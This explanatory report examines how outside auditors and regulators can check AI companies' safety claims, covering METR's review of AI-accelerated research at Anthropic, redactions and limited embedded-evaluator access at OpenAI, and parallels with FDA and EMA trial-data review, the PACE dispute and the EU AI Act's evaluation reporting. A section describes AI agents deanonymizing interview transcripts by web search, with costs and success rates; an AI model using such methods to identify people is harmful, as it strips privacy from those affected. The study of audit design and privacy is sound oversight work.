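From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

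METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was able to publish its main measurement of 1.9 times that rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), the range of 1.1 to 2.9 from other reasonable choices in the analysis, and the result of 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists some of the withheld information, including estimates of progress in algorithms and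 details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Outsiders can't easily assess whether Anthropic was right to remove so much, because they would need to see the redacted material. METR could assess the redactions in an earlier document, Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, because it had seen the unredacted version. Its review found that the redactions were accurately marked and, on balance, justified by the reasons Anthropic gave in public (METR, 2025). METR also received the unredacted version of the next such report, about Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Readers who trust an assessor lose less to redactions when that assessor has vouched for them.

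The public version of another report, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, omits details that METR saw. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

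The public sentence was consistent with this, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also says those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

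METR noticed this from a number that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and didn't need transcripts. When a result is close to a threshold, publishing the estimate and its uncertainty may help readers more than publishing a few sample outputs.

A company can also narrow an assessment before there are any findings to redact. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so what it would have found is unknown. Readers know about the check because METR disclosed the cancellation.

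### Who pays, and who needs whom

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. At Anthropic, it used the models mostly to analyse data. Transluce is also taking no money for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and desks. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which is that an auditor could lose income by displeasing a client. But someone else, usually a donor, then has to fund every audit, which may limit how many take place.

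Evaluators can also face non-financial pressure. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that this affected its four-company study. It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, as many careful authors would anyway. METR also says that criticising redactions could affect its future access, whereas a company that loses one evaluator is not similarly harmed if it can invite another.

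Evaluators and companies also recruit from the same small group of specialists. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had received and declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee involved, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, though a company could misuse it to keep out a persistent critic.

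Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report by the news site *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but it would still be odd for a regulator to rely on Goodfire to assess a company that had recently tried to buy it.

### Whether assessors have the access companies promised

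The pilots followed a promise of broader access. On 12 September 2026, after Amodei had proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

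Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

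OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

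Both descriptions seem accurate. Reading raw reasoning, training transcripts and monitoring records is much more than outside testers could do a year earlier, but clearly less than an employee can do. Mowshowitz is pleased that the pilots are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment. He adds that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

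How much the missing access matters depends on what an assessor is checking. To check whether OpenAI graded a deception test correctly, Transluce needs the transcripts and the grading rules, and internal chat would add little. But if OpenAI had run the test four times and put only the best result in its safety case, the transcripts of that run would look normal. An employee who remembered the other three runs, or a message from someone complaining about them, would be far more useful. Von Arx similarly says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

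The restrictions on conversation could therefore undermine the item-level access. Assessors can ask for any record they have heard of, but they are most likely to hear of one from employees.

### The White House accord and AEF-1

OpenAI presents its pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which gives companies until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors. Mowshowitz considers this plausible, but notes that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. Anyone can verify whether a company has hired an auditor by that date, but what the auditor may read and publish depends on the terms of the agreement. OpenAI's four agreements already differ widely on those terms.

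Standard terms would make it harder for a company to hire an auditor but show it almost nothing. The AI Evaluator Forum has published one candidate, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions under which it worked in the pilot, but this doesn't commit it to meeting every part of the standard.

Documentation of this kind would still be useful if other evaluators adopted it. Readers who want to compare the METR, Apollo and Transluce agreements have to piece together the terms from blog posts, footnotes and social media threads that describe access differently. For item-level outputs, the most useful details would be how many records exist, how many the evaluator saw, and who chose those.

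OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, based on broader access, but they have not settled the details.

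## What regulators of medicines and of AI can demand

The evaluators now working at OpenAI can read only what the company agrees to show them, but a regulator with legal powers can require a company to hand over data. Drug regulators have had such powers for decades, though the two best known have used them differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives individual patients' data and reruns the company's analysis. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has mostly worked from the company's reports, and began a small pilot of analysing patients' data in 2022.

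### How the FDA checks a company's analysis

Federal regulations (eCFR) require a company that wants to sell a new drug in the US to send the FDA tables of data on each patient in each of its main trials. The company may leave out a table only if the FDA agrees in advance that it is irrelevant.

Unless the FDA waives the requirement, the company must also send the full case report form for every patient who died during a trial or dropped out because of an adverse event. This includes patients on placebo and cases where nobody blamed the drug. The rule selects the files most likely to reveal harm, much as Le Noury and colleagues did with Study 329, instead of leaving the selection to the company or relying on a random sample. An equivalent rule for AI might cover the transcript of every refusal, every failed task and every run that the company excluded or regraded.

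The FDA can then ask for more forms. If the company takes longer than 30 days to send them, the agency may extend its review, so a company waiting to sell a drug has a strong reason to send them on time.

Companies must use standard data formats, according to FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026). A primer for academic researchers, *EFSPI/PSI working group on data sharing*, explains that the company sends patient-level data so that an FDA statistician can re-analyse the study and confirm its main conclusions. Medical reviewers also run analyses and, according to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, from an archived FDA handbook, may examine a group of patients that the company did not analyse, or disagree with the company about which patients should count. A medical reviewer who gets a different result is likely to ask the statistician to check it.

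### The deaths in the Anturane trial

In the late 1970s the drug company Ciba-Geigy tested Anturane, a gout drug, on more than 1,500 people who had recently had a heart attack. The company reported fewer cardiac deaths on the drug than on placebo, and far fewer sudden deaths in the first six months. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the interim and final results. An advisory committee recommended approving the drug to prevent early sudden death, but the FDA refused in April 1980.

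Temple (2018), in *Data Quality*, gives an insider's account of the review. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, had checked the deaths himself.

| Deaths | Placebo | Anturane |
|---|---|---|
| All cardiac deaths, company's count | 62 | 43 |
| All cardiac deaths, with excluded patients restored | 63 | 51 |
| Early sudden deaths, company's count | 24 | 6 |
| Early sudden deaths, after the FDA checked about half of all deaths | 18 | 11 |

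The first change came from restoring nine patients whom the company had excluded after they died, eight of them on Anturane. The company had excluded three because they had not taken their medicine, and the other six because it decided they should never have entered the trial. With them included, the reduction in cardiac deaths fell from 31% to 19%, and the p-value rose from 0.058 to more than 0.2. Anyone with a list of the patients, their dates of death and their dates of exclusion could have found these exclusions.

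The second change required reading about individual deaths. A death counted as sudden if it came within 60 minutes of the first symptoms, unless an autopsy showed a heart attack. Yet the company had classed a placebo patient's death as sudden when it came after three and a half hours of chest pain. Two other patients each had a second heart attack and later died. The company classed the placebo patient's death, 20 days after the attack, as sudden, and the Anturane patient's death, 26 days after the attack, as a heart attack.

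If the drug did nothing and the groups were equal in size, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 in about one in 700 trials, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 11 in about one in four.

The 18 and 11 are not a reliable corrected count. Temple reviewed the deaths by himself, knew which treatment each patient had received, and focused on the early sudden deaths. He took the discrepancies as evidence that the company's classification was unreliable and didn't try to redo it. The finding about exclusions is firmer because it required no judgement about why anyone died.

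The FDA also needed luck and persistence to get that far. It became suspicious after the US National Institutes of Health mentioned that one patient's classification had changed. The company first submitted typed versions of the case report forms without the pages that described each death, and an FDA reviewer had to demand the handwritten originals. Even an agency with a right to the records has to know which ones are missing, and so does Transluce at OpenAI.

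### Pooling records from rival companies

A regulator can also combine records from companies that would not share them with each other. Psychiatric News reports that in 2004 the FDA analysed individual patients' data from 24 trials of nine antidepressants in 4,582 young people. Codes such as "emotional lability" could have hidden suicidal events in these trials, as they did in Study 329. The National Academies' *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010) reports that the FDA asked companies for written accounts of individual cases so that it could reclassify the events under one set of categories.

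The FDA found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of patients on antidepressants and 2% of those on placebo, according to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*. None of the patients died by suicide. Another analysis, using different statistical methods, put the figures at 3% and 2%. Both analyses found a higher rate on the drugs, but how much higher is less certain.

The average trial had about 190 patients. If half of them took the drug, one trial would have had about four cases on the drug and two on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a company that coded its records honestly could not have settled the question with one such trial. Rare misbehaviour by AI models presents the same difficulty. A regulator that received outputs from several companies' tests could regrade them all by one standard.

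### What the European pilot found

Teams from national agencies assess applications for the EMA. Companies normally send them summaries, or individual patients' data as listings in PDF files, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. Such listings are hard to analyse, so a team that doubts a result may have to ask the company and wait for an answer. European regulators could already request data in a usable form, but did not do so routinely.

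In the pilot, companies voluntarily send structured data with an application, and regulators or their contractors analyse it. The first application entered in September 2022. *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) lists ten applications by June 2025, eight for new authorisations and two for changes to existing ones. EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) reports thirteen by December 2025 and calls the pilot successful.

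EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* contains the most detailed results, which cover the first five applications. In a survey, 83% of participants saw some added value for assessing medicines, such as a better understanding of the evidence or fewer questions to the company, and 93% saw some for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Participants thought statistical analysis helped most with complex applications and with drugs whose benefits and risks were in dispute.

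These are opinions, presumably from a small number of people, and the report describes no case in which the data reversed a decision. The companies also volunteered, and any with something to hide would probably have stayed out. The pilot is therefore better evidence that regulators find the data useful than of how often the data would expose a false claim.

It also showed that even experienced regulators need to do a lot of work before they can use such records well. Agencies had limited knowledge of the data standards, varied in their analytical skill, and needed more statistical programmers and biostatisticians. Participants still saw no sign that the extra work had harmed their assessments. EMA recommended investigating the use of simple data summaries for every application and deeper analysis for selected ones.

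The EU may later require companies to send patient-level data with every initial application. The European Commission proposed this as part of a reform on which EU legislators reached political agreement in December 2025, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. The new regulation will apply 24 months after it enters into force, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Unpacking the EU Pharma Package* (2026).

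### Records the public never sees

The FDA has traditionally received more trial data than the EMA but released less of it. *Open data 5 years on* (2016) reports that the FDA treated clinical study reports as confidential commercial information, with few exceptions, while the EMA released them on request. The patient-level data that the FDA receives are even less likely to become public, according to *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence*.

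This shows that a regulator can check individual records without publishing them. But secrecy can keep a regulator's conclusions from people who need them, as it did with Study 329. After the Anturane review, by contrast, Temple and a colleague published their criticisms, so others could learn what had gone wrong without receiving every patient's file.

### The EU's powers over AI companies

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request documentation from companies that supply general-purpose AI models, along with any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most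 capable models. A company that withholds information or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Neither article mentions individual test outputs, but "any additional information" is broad enough to include them if the Commission can show that it needs them. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. Outsiders may struggle to tell how firmly the AI Office uses its powers, since the Act protects the confidentiality of what companies send.

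The Act sets general duties for the most advanced models, including evaluation, risk reduction and the reporting of serious incidents. The details are in a code that companies may sign to demonstrate compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act. The code, however, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

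Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what signatories must send the AI Office in a Model Report:

- a description of the model, its versions and uses, and the principles it is meant to follow, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives);
- a detailed justification for treating its risks as acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed;
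- the company's process for identifying, modelling and estimating risks, with its assumptions and uncertainties;
- "all results" of evaluations relevant to those risks, with an explanation of how the company ran and scored each test and drew out the model's abilities;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any particular transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk;
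- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators received, and any available reports from the outsiders;
- the company's safety and security measures, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months;
- any developments that materially change the wider risks, such as a new training technique.

A company that claims its model is as safe as an earlier one must also justify the comparison, and small companies may give less detail.

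### What five samples can and cannot show

The requirement for samples gives the AI Office some item-level evidence from every relevant test without having to ask for it. Suppose a company runs 20 evaluations and sends five samples from each. If a fault affects 5% of the outputs in every test, the 100 samples have a 99% chance of including an example. If it affects 5% of the outputs in only one test, the chance falls to 23%. The AI Office can request a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but the phrase is not defined. If a fault affected 1% of one test's outputs, the office would need about 300 samples from that test for a 95% chance of seeing an example.

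Samwald and colleagues do not say who selects the samples. The company writes the report, so presumably it selects them, and the AI Office must trust that they are random. The AI Office could instead ask for a numbered list of all the outputs and choose the numbers itself.

The requirement also covers only "inputs and outputs". The company must explain how it scored the test, but the measure does not explicitly require it to include each sampled answer's score, though doing so would take almost no extra effort. Without the scores, the AI Office could judge whether an answer was dangerous but could not tell whether the company had scored it the same way.

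Old outputs may be harder to obtain. Companies must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model's release, but the record-keeping measure does not mention the outputs themselves. A company could arguably keep the results and delete most of its transcripts, which would rule out a later search like the one CAISI ran on its own transcripts.

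The duty to report all relevant results is probably the stronger safeguard against selective reporting. A company that ran a test five times and reported only the most reassuring run would break its commitment. But the company is the first to judge which evaluations are relevant.

The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. In the interim report, the company must justify its decision to proceed and describe changes in the wider risks, but it need not include the evaluation results or samples. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees any outputs. The FDA, by contrast, has the records before it decides whether a company may sell a drug.

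The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. Like the FDA, the AI Office will hold records that outside researchers cannot see.

The code also requires independent evaluators to test a model before release, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company searches early and finds nobody qualified. These evaluators should receive past evaluation results where appropriate, but the code does not specifically entitle them to the outputs behind those results. After release, the company must give other independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. It normally cannot delay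 publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms protect publication more firmly than most of the agreements that METR, Apollo and Transluce have negotiated, but they mainly help outsiders run new tests.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on the largest developers of advanced models. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law does not require them to routinely give any regulator individual outputs.

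It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. In court, the state could presumably seek the transcripts as evidence. They would help establish whether a claim was false, but someone would first need a reason to suspect it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach of requiring published frameworks and summaries, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have gone further by making companies keep enough detail about their tests and results for outsiders to repeat the procedure. Those records would still have been more useful for running a new test than for checking the original answers.

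Neither state law requires an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The White House accord commits companies to hire auditors but lets the companies set the terms.

### What government institutes receive

The UK and US government institutes work with AI companies under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK institute, AISI, received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model.

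According to the same document, outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, which the company then tried to reproduce. Anthropic says that external evaluations use settings that prevent it from storing the content. The evaluators therefore have the individual outputs and the company has a summary, which is the reverse of the usual position. This protects secret test questions from the company and shows that both sides accept reasons for limiting who holds item-level records.

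But it gives the institutes records of only their own tests. Their voluntary agreements give them no legal power to demand the company's test records.

### Whether regulators should come first

There is a strong case for giving regulators the records before anyone else, because they have legal duties of confidentiality, can punish a company that sends false information, and don't depend on its goodwill for their next assignment. They can also require every company to use the same format. The European experience with PDF listings suggests that the format matters almost as much as the right to the data, because an unsearchable archive of transcripts would be of little use.

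Capacity is the main objection. European drug regulators had assessed trials for decades but still lacked some of the skills they needed when they began receiving patient-level data. The pilot took in thirteen applications in 39 months, or about one every three months. It was voluntary and deliberately small, so the agencies could work faster, but Anthropic released successive versions of its most capable models only ten weeks apart in autumn 2026. Agent transcripts would add to the burden. If they were as long as those that Kapoor and Stroebl collected, the minimum five samples from each of 20 agent tests would total the length of about 100 novels.

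This justifies being selective and using AI reviewers, but not leaving the records with the company. A regulator could run simple checks on every report, such as counting refusals and regrading the samples, and ask for full transcripts where a score is close to a threshold or the company relies heavily on one test. The EMA has similarly proposed reserving deeper analysis for difficult applications.

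A regulator can also delegate some of the reading. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for its evaluations, and the EMA used a contractor for some of its pilot. Specialists from an organisation such as METR or Transluce could examine records that the regulator had demanded, under its confidentiality rules and without needing to stay on good terms with the company. The EMA found that contractors can be less flexible when their tasks and deadlines are fixed in advance. That would be a serious problem in reading transcripts, because the first unexpected finding often determines what to look for next. The contract should therefore allow the experts to ask for more.

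## Privacy, trade secrets and dangerous content

Experts who read a company's records for a regulator would have to keep them confidential, but companies still have reasons not to share them at all. The records may contain private information about people, reveal trade secrets, explain how to do something dangerous, or spoil a test by ending up in the training data of later models. These risks are real, but most are much greater when a company publishes its records than when it shows them to one auditor.

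### The refusal to release the PACE data

People who join a medical study share details of their health because researchers promise to keep those details confidential. If strangers can obtain them, participants may be harmed and fewer people may volunteer for future studies. Queen Mary University of London made this argument for more than two years about PACE, a £5 million trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome.

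The trial compared four groups, with 641 patients in total. One group received only specialist medical care. The others also received cognitive behavioural therapy, graded exercise, or pacing, in which patients match their activity to the energy they have. In 2011 the investigators reported that the first two therapies helped. *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013) reported that 22% of patients had recovered after each of these two therapies, compared with 7% after medical care alone.

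The investigators had loosened their definition of recovery after publishing the trial's protocol. Patients rated their physical function from 0 to 100, and the protocol required a score of at least 85 for recovery. The 2013 paper required only 60. Patients needed a score of 65 or less to enter the trial, so someone could get slightly worse on this scale and still meet this part of the definition, although there were further conditions about fatigue, overall health and diagnosis. White and colleagues explained that about half of working-age adults would fail the original threshold. They set the new one at one standard deviation (24) below the average for English adults (84).

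In March 2014 Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, asked the university for the data he needed to apply the original definitions. As a public body, the university had to answer under the UK's Freedom of Information Act unless an exemption applied. (AI companies have no such duty.) According to Pearce and Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Rethinking the "release and forget" ethos of the Freedom of Information Act*, the data had one row for each of 640 patients, with an identification number and 13 scores but no name, location, gender or ethnicity.

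The university refused. In October 2015 the Information Commissioner's Office found that the university had misapplied all four exemptions it relied on and ordered it to release the data within 35 days (ICO, 2015). The university appealed, and in August 2016 a tribunal dismissed the appeal by two votes to one.

*Disclosure of clinical trial data ordered*, a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, explains how the tribunal answered the main arguments. The university feared that activists could identify patients by combining the scores with National Health Service records. The tribunal found this implausible, because an NHS employee would have to break professional and legal duties to help them. It also found too little evidence that release would deter volunteers or funders. The university had already given anonymised data to selected scientists, which suggested that it trusted the anonymisation.

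*Tribunal orders university to release data from PACE chronic fatigue study* (Torjesen, 2016) quotes the tribunal on the university's "seeming reluctance" to engage with academics who might challenge the findings. Keith Geraghty, a researcher at the University of Manchester, said the PACE team had first ignored his request for the data and then refused it.

Pearce and Stalla-Bourdillon think the tribunal's view of privacy was too simple. A scientist who has signed a confidentiality agreement poses a different risk from the general public, so sharing data with the scientist doesn't show that sharing it with everyone is safe. The tribunal also assumed that an intruder would have no specialist knowledge and would not break the law, and it hardly considered whether new technology might later make identification easier. These are good general criticisms, though a table of 13 scores contains little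 that an intruder could use.

British tribunals have not settled how remote a risk of identification has to be. CMS Law-Now's *University ordered to disclose children’s clinical trial data* (2019) describes a later case in which a tribunal reasoned much as the PACE tribunal had. But in the Upper Tribunal's *NHS Business Services Authority v Information Commissioner and Spivack* (2021), a more senior judge held that the test is actual identification, with no qualification for remoteness or likelihood. That ruling may make the PACE tribunal's reasoning harder to repeat.

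### What the PACE data showed

Matthees and Geraghty co-wrote the reanalysis, *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018). It applied the protocol's definitions as closely as the released data allowed.

| | Behavioural therapy | Graded exercise | Medical care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered, published definition | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, protocol definition | 7% | 4% | 3% |
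| Improved, published definition | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Improved, protocol definition | 20% | 21% | 10% |

Under the protocol's definition, the differences in recovery could easily have been due to chance. Whether the differences in improvement were significant depends on whether and how one corrects for multiple comparisons. The p-values against medical care alone were 0.015 for behavioural therapy and 0.010 for exercise, both below the usual limit of 0.05. Researchers who make several comparisons often divide that limit by the number of comparisons to reduce the chance of a false positive. The protocol listed six comparisons, which gives a limit of 0.008, and neither therapy meets it. A later analysis plan listed five, which gives a limit of 0.010, and only exercise meets it, narrowly.

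Three of the investigators replied in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* that the correct number was two. The limit would then be 0.025, and both therapies would pass. They also wrote that the trial's oversight committees had approved the changes to how the main outcomes were scored before anyone analysed the data, and that the original recovery thresholds were so high that hardly anyone could meet them. They added that even under those thresholds, recovery was about twice as common with the two therapies as in the other two groups.

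Wilshire and colleagues object that the investigators changed the definition of recovery more than a year after the trial ended, and that the "normal range" used to set the new threshold came from a sample that included very old and chronically ill people. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial*, trace the dispute to a disagreement over whether a protocol is a preliminary plan that investigators can improve, as the investigators hold, or a contract, as their critics hold.

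The patients' records can't settle that disagreement, but they did show the results under the original definitions, which no peer-reviewed paper from the trial had reported. Outsiders needed the records only because the investigators had not published those results. Soon after the order to release the data, the investigators posted figures for improvement under the protocol's definition that matched the reanalysis. They could have published these figures in 2011 without disclosing any patient's scores. An AI company that changes a scoring rule after a test could similarly publish the result under both rules, which would remove one reason for outsiders to want its records.

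### How often attackers identify patients

Anonymisation of health data can fail, but the failure rate varies widely with how well the owner did it. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) covers 14 attempts to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. The attackers identified 26% of the records on average, and 34% in health data. But most of the studies were small, and the confidence interval for health data runs from 0% to 74%.

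Only one of the attacks on health data involved records whose owner had followed a recognised standard for removing identifying details. The attackers identified 0.013% of those records, or about two in 15,000. One well-protected dataset is not much evidence, and the lead author had an interest in the result. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) later disclosed in *Correction* that he had founded Privacy Analytics, a data anonymisation company.

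That company also anonymised the document used in a more directly relevant test. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) describes how a separate team tried to identify 500 American patients in the report of an eye-drop trial, using social media, death records and other sources. The team found six possible matches, all with low confidence, after about 24 hours of work for each. The matches were hard to check because the manufacturer didn't know the patients' names. In earlier studies about 23% of suspected matches proved correct, so perhaps one or two of the six were right. Some of the authors worked for Privacy Analytics or for Novartis, whose subsidiary had sponsored the trial.

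Even a low re-identification rate can affect many people in a large dataset. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* estimates that a simulated attack could correctly identify 0.84% of the 113,000 patients in a set of insurance claims, or about 950 people. Combining separate releases can also increase the risk. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications* reports that reviewers at a drug company found several cases in which a journal article and a public trial report together made a participant easier to identify.

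### AI agents that identify speakers

Conversations contain far more clues to a person's identity than tables of scores, and AI has made those clues much cheaper to follow. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 people about how they used AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to discuss work they had published, and had AI agents search the web for that work. The agents linked six of the interviews to specific publications. Some were dissertations, which have a single author and so point to one person. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

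When Li reported this, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had assured some participants that nothing they shared would "be personally attributed" to them. Those participants may not have understood how easily a stranger could find their names.

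A larger study, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), included a similar attack on 33 of the scientists and identified nine. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, then tried all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They had no list of the true identities and couldn't tell how many people they had missed, so they generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose names they knew. The best AI systems correctly named 47% to 48% of those people. The rate would probably be lower for most of the population, because everyone in this group had posted about themselves on Reddit and linked to a web page.

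Deleting names gave little protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that the models had been able to identify, and at least one model still identified 85% of them. The models' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. When the six strongest set-ups expressed high confidence, 89% to 97% of their answers were correct, so an attacker could ignore answers given with less confidence.

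### The ChatGPT logs

A US court had to weigh the privacy of conversations against the need for evidence when *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, but the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The order gave the conversations only to the publishers' side, for use in the lawsuit under court-imposed confidentiality.

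In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI over its handling of evidence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accuse the company of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content. They also say OpenAI made the data it supplied unfit for analysis, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026). These are one side's allegations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the copyright case was still waiting for a summary judgment ruling at the beginning of November.

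Auditors should expect this problem whether or not the last allegation is true, because whoever removes the identifying details from records also decides how much useful detail is left.

### Which test records contain private information

Most safety tests raise few privacy concerns because they use invented prompts. A virology question or a deliberately broken program doesn't come from a real patient or user. Privacy is therefore a poor reason to withhold the model's answers to such a test, even from the public.

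OpenAI has built some of its harder safety tests from real users' prompts. Given Wen and Li's results, a company can't assume that deleting names makes such prompts safe to publish. It could publish invented substitutes, but readers would see a different test from the one given to the model. An auditor would need the originals, or at least a sample of them to compare with the substitutes.

The evaluations that most resemble clinical trials involve human participants, such as novices who attempt laboratory work with a model's help, or specialists whose scores provide a comparison. A company can avoid much of the privacy problem by asking participants in advance to let an auditor read their records. Patients in the PACE trial had agreed that independent scientists could receive anonymised data under a confidentiality agreement, so a confidential audit would have fitted their consent much better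 than publication did.

One test can mix all these kinds of material. If a company records where each item came from, it can release the invented items before deciding what to do with the rest.

### What drug companies called commercially confidential

Drug companies long argued that trial reports contain trade secrets. Trials are expensive, and a rival can learn from a report which doses, patients and measurements worked. It could then design a cheaper trial, or perhaps use the knowledge to support its own application in another country.

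In 2013 AbbVie and InterMune sued the EMA to stop it giving trial reports to people who had requested them. The reports covered AbbVie's arthritis drug Humira and InterMune's lung drug Esbriet. A judge temporarily blocked the releases, but the EU's highest court overturned that decision. Neither suit led to a final ruling on whether the reports were confidential, because AbbVie withdrew in 2014 after the EMA accepted a redacted version, and InterMune later dropped its case.

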